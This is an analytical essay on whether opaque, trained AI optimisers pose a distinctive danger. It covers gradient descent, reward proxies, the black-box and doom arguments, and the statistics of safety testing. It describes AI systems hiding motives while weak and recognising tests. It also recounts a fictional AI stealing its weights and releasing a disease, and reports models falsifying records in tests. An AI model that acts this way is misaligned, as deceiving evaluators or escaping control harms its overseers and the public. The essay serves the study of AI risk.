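# Whether powerful but opaque optimisers pose a distinctive danger

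## What an opaque optimiser is, and how the argument from opacity runs

An opaque optimiser is an AI system that reliably produces outcomes that score well on some measure, but whose makers cannot explain its workings well enough to predict what it will do in new situations. The usual examples are large neural networks, including the language models behind products such as ChatGPT. Engineers create such a network by running an automatic search that adjusts billions of numbers until the network's behaviour scores well, rather than by writing rules for how it should answer a question or carry out a task. They then study how the resulting network works, so far with partial success.

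Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a very capable system of this kind would be dangerous in a way that other technologies are not. Some think it would almost certainly destroy humanity. Others make the more modest claim that opacity leaves no one with grounds for calling the system safe. Critics of both views reply that people have long relied on things they understood poorly and have kept the risks tolerable. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "optimiser" and "opaque" each have several meanings, and an argument that works under one meaning can fail under another.

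### Optimisation and how to count it

An optimisation process is a search that generates options, scores them by some measure, and keeps or moves towards those that score better. Natural selection fits this description, and so does a program that tries thousands of wing shapes and keeps the one with the least drag.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to count how much selecting such a process has done. Rank all the possible outcomes by preference, and count how many are at least as good as the one that the process reached. If there are N possible outcomes and K of them are at least that good, the optimisation power in bits is

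log₂(N / K).

Picking the best of 1,024 options is 10 bits of selection, because 1,024 is two multiplied by itself ten times. Settling for any of the best four gives only 8 bits. Each bit halves the target, so an outcome that chance would match once in a million tries represents about 20 bits, and one in a trillion about 40.

The count depends on the size of the target, not on the effort of hitting it or the effects on anything outside the ranking. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagined a task of writing ten million binary digits with no two neighbours alike. Only two strings qualify, so success earns 9,999,999 bits, yet a program of a few lines can do it. Another reader imagined a machine whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. It can earn only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a structure around a star to power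 its checks that the coin is gone. Yudkowsky granted that nobody could calculate the exact figure for most real problems and offered the count as an ideal standard. People who warn of "powerful" optimisers mean systems that can have large effects on the world, which bits of selection do not measure.

### How training produces a system without a design

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Numbers that stand for words or pixels enter, pass through layers of connected nodes, and come out as a prediction or an action. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine whether the output is nonsense or useful advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training produces the patterns that the network relies on, without programmers coding them by hand.

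No one knows how to choose good weights in advance. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, developers start a language model with random weights and give it a snippet of text, and the model predicts the next word. A separate algorithm then nudges the weights in the direction that makes the correct word slightly more likely. The cycle repeats trillions of times. The standard method for the nudge is gradient descent. Write L(w) for the error, or "loss", that the network makes with weights w. The update is

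w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where ∇L(w) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and η is a small step size. A walker in fog who always steps downhill follows much the same rule. Nothing in it refers to what a weight is for, or to why a change helped.

Predicting text does not by itself yield a helpful assistant, so developers continue with other methods, one of which is reinforcement learning. Here the network makes an attempt, such as an answer, a piece of code or a series of actions, and a scorer assigns it a number called the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. In a simple version the change in the weights is

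Δw = η (R − b) ∇log p(a),

where R is the reward, b the average reward, and p(a) the probability that the network gave to the attempt a. The reward may come from a human rater, from a program that checks whether code runs, or from a second network that imitates human raters.

Whatever its source, the reward is a measurable proxy for what people want. A rater's approval stands in for a good answer, and a passed test stands in for working software. Gradient descent uses only the proxy to update the model, so it cannot correct for situations where the proxy differs from what people want.

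Engineers choose the data, the layout of the network, the loss or reward and the step size, but they do not specify how the finished network should solve any problem. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company designs the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge. A trained network therefore comes with no design document. When ordinary software fails, a programmer can often find the faulty line and work out what its author meant it to do. Training sets a network's billions of weights, and no one intended any of them to do a particular job.

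In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott offers the comparison of engineers who adjust a machine of cogs and levers until it emits the right exhaust fumes for each input, then discover that it has also learned to drive. The engineers know what they trained the machine to do and can inspect every cog, but they do not know why it drives or which cogs steer it.

"The optimiser" can refer to either the training process or the trained system. The training process is certainly an optimiser, but it is not very opaque, since its rule fits on one line. The trained system is opaque, but it need not search for anything. A Toyota Corolla, to use Yudkowsky's example, is the product of a great deal of optimisation without being an optimiser itself. Some trained systems may search over actions using an internal goal of their own. Researchers call such a system a learned optimiser or mesa-optimiser, and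 they disagree about how readily training produces one. Even if training optimised hard for reward, we need a further premise to conclude that the trained system pursues reward.

### What kind of opacity matters

Opacity also has several meanings. It can mean a lack of access, as when a company keeps its weights secret, which disclosure would fix. It can also mean access without understanding. Researchers can read every weight of a language model and record how every component responds to a given prompt, but Quanta Magazine reports that these numbers do not explain the model's behaviour. One reason, according to Gao and colleagues in the technical paper behind OpenAI's post, is that individual neurons respond in patterns that match no human concept. Finally, opacity can mean being unable to predict how the system will behave in untested situations.

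Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) gives the best-known philosophical definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that is relevant to knowing the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, which perform too many calculations too quickly for any person or group to follow. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to current language models, on the grounds that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to an output in real time.

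Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) identifies three causes of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, observers' lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how the algorithms work at scale and how humans reason. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* notes that only the third is a variant of the opacity Humphreys described. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from any limitation of the observer.

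An argument about danger cannot rest on opacity that comes from secrecy or lack of skill, because the worry is about systems that are opaque even to their makers, who have the weights and the training to study them. Humphreys' definition, however, covers too much. It counts as opaque a program that plays provably correct checkers from the opening position, because no human could check all its calculations. Yudkowsky, replying to readers of his post, called such a program the maximally powerful optimiser for that game. Yet its makers know the important fact about it, that no opponent can force it into a worse result than the game allows. In an earlier essay, Crooked Timber (2026) notes that people have long recognised opacity of Humphreys' sort in nature, in society and in their own minds.

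The argument from opacity requires that people with full access to a system cannot explain it well enough to predict whether its behaviour in new situations will stay within acceptable bounds. Being unable to foresee each step is not enough. Yudkowsky pointed out that talk of optimisation is useful exactly where an observer cannot predict the intermediate steps but can predict the narrow range in which the outcome will fall. For example, a chess program's next move may surprise its author even when its victory does not. Opacity in this sense comes in degrees, and better methods of inspection could reduce it.

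Not everyone accepts even that much. Trott recounts that an anonymous reviewer criticised one of his manuscripts by objecting that researchers already know, more or less, how language models work. He does not think this view is widespread. It probably rests on an ambiguity, since researchers know which operations a network performs but mostly do not know which behaviours those operations produce together.

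### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication), raised an early version of this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He discussed checkers programs that compared the games they had won with those they had lost and adjusted the weights they gave to strategic factors. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that with this technique, the designer loses an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

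Wiener was chiefly concerned with time. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but they might do so long after it had finished its task. An off switch would not solve the problem, because the operator might not know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand up because they lack signals about the position of their limbs. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In one of his examples, a machine trained on war games whose scoring rules differ from what the nation wants might win on points at the cost of national survival.

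Wiener's machines were hard to understand because they were fast, whereas researchers can now halt a network, inspect it for months and still lack an explanation of how it works. Wiener also assumed that a person puts the purpose into the machine. In training today, people supply a proxy for what they want, and any purpose the trained system has is a result of the search.

### The black-box argument

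AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has published a compact modern version. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set it out in four steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity as a whole):

1. So far, people have developed technology largely by understanding the mechanisms involved.
2. Developers make AI systems by starting from random ones and modifying them repeatedly towards desired behaviour, so they do not understand the mechanisms that the finished systems use.
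3. Systems whose mechanisms nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences than well-understood systems.
4. If such systems are powerful, the undesired consequences may be catastrophic in scale.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Grace and colleagues state without defending. One defence is that understanding a system makes it possible to predict failures without causing them. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands can calculate the load that would bring it down, whereas evidence about a black box comes almost entirely from trials, which cover only the situations somebody thought to try. But the comparison in step 3 is complicated because, for many tasks, no well-understood system is equally capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that deep learning succeeded at work where hand-programmed and rule-based methods had failed. A transparent program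 that translates badly may cause more undesired consequences than an opaque one that translates well. Step 3 is most convincing for rare and severe faults, where a good average record gives little reassurance.

Grace and colleagues list two counterarguments. The first, against step 1, is that building without understanding may not be so unusual. Drug development, for instance, appears to involve much trial and error with little understanding of how the drugs work. The second is that the argument gives a reason to think the risk is unusually high but does not estimate its size, so it does not show that the risk to humanity is more than negligible.

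That second objection is correct as a point of logic, because step 3 is a comparison and step 4 says "may". If opacity multiplies the chance of a disaster by ten, it could raise that chance from one in ten million to one in a million, or from one in fifty to one in five. All four steps are consistent with either case. It may be telling that AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* names people who have discussed eight of the ten arguments favourably, but none for this one. The most prominent pessimists supplement "nobody understands it" with claims about what the system will pursue and how well it will resist correction.

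There are two conclusions to distinguish. The *narrow claim* is that the makers of an opaque optimiser cannot rule out harmful faults beforehand, and that the possible harm grows with the system's power. The *broad claim* is that building a sufficiently powerful opaque optimiser will probably end in human extinction or permanent loss of control.

The narrow claim is in one respect weaker than step 3. A system could fail less often than any alternative even if its makers could not show that it would not fail disastrously. To move from the narrow claim to the broad one, someone has to show that faulty systems would tend to pursue wrong goals competently, that these goals would conflict with human control, and that people would fail to notice or correct the faults in time. Opacity is relevant to all three points, most obviously the last, but it does not establish any of them.

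### What would make the danger distinctive

Every powerful technology can do harm. The danger from opaque optimisers is distinctive only if other technologies do not share it, and checking this requires two comparisons.

One comparison is with powerful things that are poorly understood but do not optimise, such as a drug with an unknown mechanism. The drug may injure patients in ways that no trial revealed, but it does not change its effects in response to doctors' attempts to limit the damage. If the danger of AI came from opacity alone, it would be the danger of such a drug on a larger scale, and the methods society already uses for drugs would be the natural place to start.

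The other comparison is with optimisers that people fully understand. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. The fault is in the factory's target, and would be there even if people could understand the whole program. Several of the arguments that AI Impacts collects also concern bad targets rather than opacity. The argument from competent agents with bad goals, for example, has no premise about opacity, and AI Impacts observes that it also appears to apply to human groups such as corporations. If the whole danger lay in strong pursuit of a bad target, making the system transparent would remove it only if someone read the target, saw that it was wrong and could change it.

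Any distinctive danger would have to come from the combination of power and opacity. The system could reach its target in ways its makers had not foreseen, and they could not find out before it acted which target training had given it. An unpredictable drug cannot pursue a target in this way, and the bottle factory's makers could find out its target in advance.

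## The view that such a system would almost certainly destroy us

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the broad claim in its most confident form. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they write that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. They define a superintelligence as a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. No such system existed when they wrote, and Kraus notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that they were not worried about the systems that did exist.

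They expect somebody to build a superintelligence eventually, since some AI companies openly plan to and nothing in physics rules it out. But the title is a conditional, so the argument is mainly about what would happen if somebody did.

### The argument in six premises

The argument needs six premises. The label after each shows whether it depends on the system's opacity or on its power alone.

1. Engineers grow AIs rather than crafting them, so nobody can tell from a system's weights how it will behave. (*Opacity.*)
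2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also makes it pursue goals. (*Power alone.*)
3. Training shapes what the system does, but leaves open which motives lie behind the behaviour, and developers cannot look inside to choose between them. (*Opacity.*)
4. The resulting motives are unlikely to favour us, because a superhuman system that pursued them efficiently would have little use for living humans. (*Power alone.*)
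5. In a conflict with humanity, the system would win. (*Power alone.*)
6. Its makers would not find and correct the wrong motives before it was strong enough to win. (*Opacity and power.*)

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe trained AIs as "grown, not crafted". They compare AI engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour. They contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant and predicted, with some confidence, what changing a number would do.

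In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" to describe how a system behaves, without implying that it feels anything. They would say that the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. Protecting the queen helps to win games, so any successful chess program will protect its queen. They argue that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks will likewise produce one that pursues goals. This step of the argument doesn't depend on opacity, since Deep Blue wanted to win in the same sense and its makers fully understood how it worked.

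The third premise is about which ends such a system would pursue. Many different motives could produce the same good behaviour during training, much as evolution favoured reproduction and produced people who crave ice cream. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, recounts the book's example of Mink, an imaginary chatbot that a company trains to maximise users' engagement. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day while expressing delight. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that version unrealistically tidy. With a small complication, Mink prefers artificial conversation partners, so it kills the humans and builds partners it likes better. With a larger complication, strings of nonsense trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation could. In every version, while Mink is still weak, it tells the company that it wants good conversations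 with people, because that answer keeps the company satisfied.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity fighting such a system to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, so a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person, and it could copy itself in minutes. Three chapters of their book tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself and releases a disease. People then give it enormous computing power to look for cures. The story is an example, since nobody could predict the actual route. Yudkowsky and Soares add that humanity would get only one attempt at building such a system safely, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

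### Whether opacity carries weight

Two years before the book, MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) listed ten reasons for expecting catastrophe, three of which directly involve opacity. One is that complex safety-critical software usually goes wrong, especially when its structure resembles undocumented code. Another is that current methods mostly let developers adjust behavioural proxies, and that developers cannot, for instance, train a system against killing people by showing it real cases in which it killed someone. The third is that nobody can inspect a powerful system to confirm that it represents the intended goal or is thinking only about the intended topic.

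Elsewhere in the list, MIRI argues that the danger lies in plans themselves. If someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious task, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. On this view, that is because successful plans for hard tasks tend to include gathering resources and removing threats. The plan would be just as lethal if it were written out in full and anyone could in principle read it line by line before it was carried out.

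Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, questions whether its argument depends on opacity. The book's second chapter presents the fact that engineers grow AIs as evidence that AIs will have strange values which nobody can predict or control. But Collier writes that Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AIs by hand. On her account, his reason then was that an AI which rapidly improved itself into a superintelligence would undergo a sudden and extreme shift in values. If that is right, the risk comes from the nature of superintelligence, regardless of how people built the earlier, weaker system, and the chapter on growing AIs is irrelevant to it.

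A MIRI researcher replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (an abbreviation of the book's title) that the argument had never been about shifting values. Writing from memory, the researcher says the argument was that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand, or how to write a procedure that would arrive at them. Yudkowsky had never been optimistic about hand-coding, so the field's switch to training did not take away a method he had thought safe.

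The reply may well be right about the history, but it does not answer most of Collier's logical point. If crafted and grown systems both end up with wrong goals, the pessimistic conclusion does not depend on opacity. Opacity can still matter because it removes a remedy. The two obvious ways to give a machine the right goal are to write the goal down correctly, or to train the machine and then check what it learned. The older argument was that people could not write the goal down, and opacity prevents them from checking what a trained machine has learned.

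Collier also thinks it may be good news that AIs are grown. Developers train today's most capable systems on human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking, and the reasons for these systems' bad behaviour have so far been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter users, for example, because flattery increases engagement, which makes money. In 2023 the Bing chatbot's "Sydney" persona flew into a jealous rage at a journalist, but by September 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, such overt hostility was extremely rare.

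*Contra Collier on IABIED*, by a MIRI researcher, asks in turn whether anyone knows what Sydney's motives were. In the comments, another MIRI researcher makes the same point about flattery, using experiments that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. If flattery came from optimising for human approval, more optimisation should produce more of it. By the commenter's reading, selecting answers with a model of human preferences increased only one of three kinds of flattery, and reinforcement learning increased two. There was also a good deal of flattery before reinforcement learning began.

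This doubt is fair, but it also applies to pessimists, who can't know that a chatbot's motives are alien if nobody knows why it flatters people. Opacity supports the narrow claim, and it counts against confident statements about what AIs want, including the book's.

### A transparent system with the wrong goal

A thought experiment separates opacity from the other ingredients. Imagine two superhuman systems, Glass and Slate. Glass is fully transparent, so its makers can explain every part of it and state its goal in a sentence. That goal is to maximise the number of people whose medical records describe them as healthy, which is slightly wrong because the makers wanted people to actually be healthy. Slate is opaque, and nobody can explain anything it does, but by luck its goal is exactly the one its makers intended.

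Once both systems are running, Glass is the dangerous one. It can raise its score by taking control of the records, and it can protect that score by stopping anyone who tries to correct them. Its makers can understand every step of this plan, but that is little help if Glass can outmanoeuvre them. Kasparov would probably still have lost to Deep Blue with a full printout of its program. Slate does no harm for as long as it runs. The power behind a wrong goal makes it dangerous, whether or not anyone can read it.

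The comparison is different on the day before the makers switch the systems on. The makers of Glass can read its goal, ask whether the records might fail to reflect health, and rewrite the goal. The makers of Slate cannot tell whether they have built Slate or a system that behaves identically in every test but has Mink's motives. Opacity prevents them from finding out while the answer could still save them.

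A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a new system has a disastrous goal, and let c be the probability that makers who can see such a goal will recognise and repair it in time. If the makers of an opaque system have no other way to catch the fault, their risk is p, while the makers of a transparent system face

p × (1 − c).

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of such systems would have disastrous goals and that transparency would let us catch 90% of those. Transparency would then cut the risk from 30% to 3%, so an opaque system would be ten times as dangerous as a transparent one. But opacity cannot raise the risk above the share of systems that have disastrous goals. Anyone who thinks disaster is nearly certain therefore needs a reason other than opacity to believe that nearly all such systems would have disastrous goals.

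There is also no guarantee that c is high. Yudkowsky and Soares are enthusiastic about interpretability, the research that tries to explain a system's behaviour from its internal computations. A decade ago they told a major philanthropic foundation that it should spend a billion dollars on the field if it could find a way to. Yet If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies warns in its supplement that being able to read an AI's internals does not automatically let anyone arrange them to their liking. On their account, transparency would help a great deal but would not fully solve the problem.

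### Whether complexity would limit the AI too

The premises about opacity are also hard to reconcile with the premise that the system would win. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes the book's remark that evolution's results are so complex that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Yudkowsky and Soares use this to explain why engineers cannot foresee what training will produce. But living cells, wars and elections are complex in the same way, and an AI that wanted to master them would have to run slow experiments in the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA", which assumes that cleverness can overcome the kind of complexity they said it could not overcome a few chapters earlier.

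This objection is strongest against a fast takeover. A system could control the world without predicting every detail of it, just as farmers bred cattle without knowing genetics. But it would need very good predictions to invent new forms of life within days and with hardly any trials. A slower system would give people more time to notice it.

Such a system would also face opponents who start with nearly all the resources. Understanding AI observes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win a world war without gaining political power, because governments controlled the factories and the armies. Kraus adds that companies could guard their weights better, biological laboratories could tighten security, and cheap language models could search an advanced system's memory and messages for signs of malice. Defenders might also have AIs nearly as capable as the attacker. Yudkowsky and Soares answer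 that people would not know how to steer those AIs well enough to keep them on our side. Whether the system would win therefore depends partly on how well people can check the AIs defending them, as well as on its power.

### What near-certainty requires

MIRI is reluctant to state a probability, but Astral Codex Ten puts MIRI's estimate at around 95 to 99%. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. To justify estimates this high, every step of the argument needs strong support.

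Few researchers dispute the first premise, so we can treat it as settled. The argument then depends on the other five all being true. The probability of that is the product of each premise's probability given that the earlier ones are true. The following numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Probability of each premise | Probability that all five hold |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
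| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% |

Someone who gives every premise a 90% probability should think disaster only somewhat more likely than not. Reaching the bottom of MIRI's apparent range requires 99% confidence in each premise, and reaching Yudkowsky's figure requires 99.9%. The argument also cannot make the conclusion more probable than its least probable premise, so a reader who is 60% sure that the system would win can be at most 60% sure of the conclusion from this argument.

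Collier objects to the certainty more than to the worry. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says she would agree with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone will die. The MIRI researcher concedes there that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not show that death is certain. Even if it is easy to foresee that a godlike system with the wrong goals would crush humanity, it is much harder to foresee how good people will be at setting an AI's goals by the time somebody first builds such a system.

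The same arithmetic gives little reason to dismiss the danger. Astral Codex Ten, whose own estimate is below 25%, argues that it is hard to choose probabilities for such a chain that leave less than a 5 to 10% chance of the full disaster within a decade.

### When multiplication understates the risk

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can also give too low a result, if people judge each premise on its own instead of assuming the earlier ones are true. Suppose that training has already produced a system with strange motives, and that its makers have missed them. The makers are then probably careless or outmatched, so the system is more likely to win than it seemed at the outset.

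A more basic mistake is to treat as one chain what is really several routes to the same end. If there are several independent routes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose that ten companies each build a superhuman system, and that each system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 89% if the risks are independent, but 20% if all ten companies use the same methods, so that their systems are safe or unsafe together. The true chance presumably lies between these figures, and is lower the more the systems have in common.

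MIRI relies heavily on this kind of reasoning. It argues that speed, mathematical skill or the ability to run on more hardware might each be enough to put an AI far ahead of human scientists, and that AI will stay near the human level for long only if none of these advantages is enough. The Yudkowsky camp therefore thinks that human survival depends on many things going right, and that a failure in any of them would lead to disaster. MIRI does not regard this as decisive, and points out that NASA usually launches its rockets successfully although many things have to go right at once. The number of ways disaster could happen is useful evidence only if one also knows how good people are at preventing them.

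The whole picture could also be wrong. Aryeh Englander raises this possibility with Yudkowsky in an exchange that MIRI reprints. Yudkowsky replies that a person who is unsure how rockets work should not therefore expect a safe landing, and that doubt does not create a chance of success. Englander answers that some experts reject the rocket comparison altogether, and that their views imply much lower risks. Yudkowsky responds that there would be optimists in every world, doomed or not, so their presence is no reason to feel reassured.

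He is right that their presence alone proves little, but their arguments might still be correct. Suppose that catastrophe is certain if MIRI's view is right and 10% likely if a rival view is right. Someone who gives the rival views a combined 10% chance of being right should then estimate the risk at 91%. To stay at 99.5%, they would have to put that combined chance below 0.6%.

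## The view that opacity removes the grounds for calling a system safe

Some people take a position between those who forecast near-certain disaster and the confident critics of that forecast. They argue that the makers of an opaque system have lost the usual reasons for believing it safe, and that this is sufficient reason to hold back if the system is powerful enough. They do not claim to know that such a system is dangerous.

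Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, set out a version of this view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that because developers did not understand their models' internal mechanisms, they could not meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and struggled to rule it out. He added that opacity also made it hard to find definitive evidence that the risk was real. Nobody could look inside a model and catch it planning a deception, so the case for deceitful AI rested on theory, which some people found compelling and others laughable. Amodei sympathised with both groups, but he expected far more capable systems within a few years and thought it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

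The 2025 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contains a related finding about safety training: "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs" (quoted in Dung and Mai, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, 2025).

The view combines a factual claim with a rule, and a person can accept the claim but reject the rule. The claim is that the makers of an opaque system cannot rule out harmful faults before running it. The rule is that the makers bear the burden of proof, so unresolved doubt about whether a powerful system is safe counts against running it.

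### What a safety claim rests on

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries write safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The evidence usually comes from tests, a record of safe use, and a design that engineers understand.

AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI for now calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft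 or reactors, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The company gains little by admitting this, which makes the admission more credible.

### How much a clean set of tests proves

Suppose that a system fails on a share p of its uses, and that testers try it on n uses picked at random. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

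p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate: a system with any higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such sets of tests.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.0003, or up to 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be zero, but the tests cannot establish that. A fault that occurs once in a million uses would go undetected in 10,000 tests 99% of the time. If ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users each asked one question a week, that fault would occur about 700 times a week.

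The formula for the chance of no failure appears in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley Research Center. They asked how long engineers would have to test a program as a black box, feeding it inputs and checking its outputs without examining its structure. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which means it fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Engineers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

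Repairing faults as they turn up does not solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the requirement after 23 repairs. But each bug caused failures less often than the one before, so finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years of running the program.

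In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about other kinds of evidence, including redundant components and good engineering practice. Each was of limited use for stricter requirements. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these often fell several orders of magnitude short of what some real applications needed.

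It is easier to run enough tests on a language model than on a flight computer. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that run very slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and testers can try ten a second, testing would take only about 16 months. A developer can likewise run many copies of a model in parallel, and three million trials are expensive but possible. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. They added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the method for judging the outputs is trustworthy.

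This second doubt is serious for AI, because a deliberate weakness in a long piece of code, or bad advice from a system that knows more than the judge, is much harder to notice than a crash. If the judge notices only a share d of the failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 600 failures per million uses if the judge catches half of all failures, and 30,000 if the judge catches one in a hundred.

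### When use differs from the tests

The bound also requires the tests to be a fair sample of later use. That requirement fails under what statisticians call *distribution shift*, when people use the system in situations unlike those in which they tested it.

Suppose that 99% of real uses resemble the tests and 1% are of a kind that no tester tried. If the failure rate is p on the familiar uses and f on the unfamiliar ones, the overall rate is

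0.99 × p + 0.01 × f.

The 10,000 clean tests indicate that p is below 0.0003, but they place no limit on f. If the system always fails in the unfamiliar situations, it fails about 10,300 times in a million rather than 300. Running a million more tests of the same kind would shrink only the first term.

For an ordinary product, testers can reduce the problem by finding out how customers use it and adding those cases to their tests. With a very powerful system, nobody can stage some of the cases that matter most. Testers can build a simulated power grid and see whether the system attacks it, but they cannot safely test whether it would behave the same way if it had a real opportunity to take control of a grid.

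### Systems that recognise a test

AI systems sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this can change how they behave. Alignment tests check whether a system acts as its makers intend. Over part of its training, OpenAI's o3 model went from recognising these tests in 2% of cases to 20.6%, though it had not trained on any of them. OpenAI published this result in September 2025 with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

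In March 2026, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* counted all written reasoning about how someone might be grading or watching the model, whether or not the model concluded that it was in a test. On one impossible programming task, the finished o3 reasoned this way in 58.3% of attempts. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of the model's turns. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since the tests are artificial and invite suspicion, but they suggest that models can detect differences between test conditions and ordinary use.

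Reasoning about the grader does no harm in itself, and OpenAI found it alongside both good and bad behaviour, but it makes a good result weaker evidence of safety. In another test, which tempted the model to falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of attempts late in one phase of training to 0.7% in the finished model. Reasoning about graders and oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or to leave its thoughts about the grader unwritten. OpenAI reported that it was still working on ways to distinguish these possibilities.

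Bayes' rule shows what is at stake. Suppose again that 30% of new systems have a disastrous goal, and that a system without one always passes the tests. If t is the chance that a system with a disastrous goal also passes, then the chance that a system which has passed is disastrous is

0.3t / (0.3t + 0.7).

When t is 5%, passing cuts the risk from 30% to about 2%. When t is 90%, because the system can usually tell that it is in a test, passing cuts the risk only to 28%. The makers of an opaque system don't know t and have no independent way to separate the two kinds. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, which can be informative but should not be relied on.

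### What an understood mechanism adds

Understanding a system's design can let people predict how it will behave in cases that nobody has tried. For example, a simple circuit that adds two 64-digit binary numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. But the circuit repeats one small unit 64 times. Each unit adds two digits and a carry from its neighbour, so it has only eight possible inputs. Someone who has checked those eight cases and the wiring between the units knows that the circuit will add any pair correctly, barring physical damage.

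When a neural network has learned addition from examples, nobody can check its method until somebody works out how it adds. Until then, its makers can report how often it was right on the sums they tried, but they have to assume it is about as accurate on the rest.

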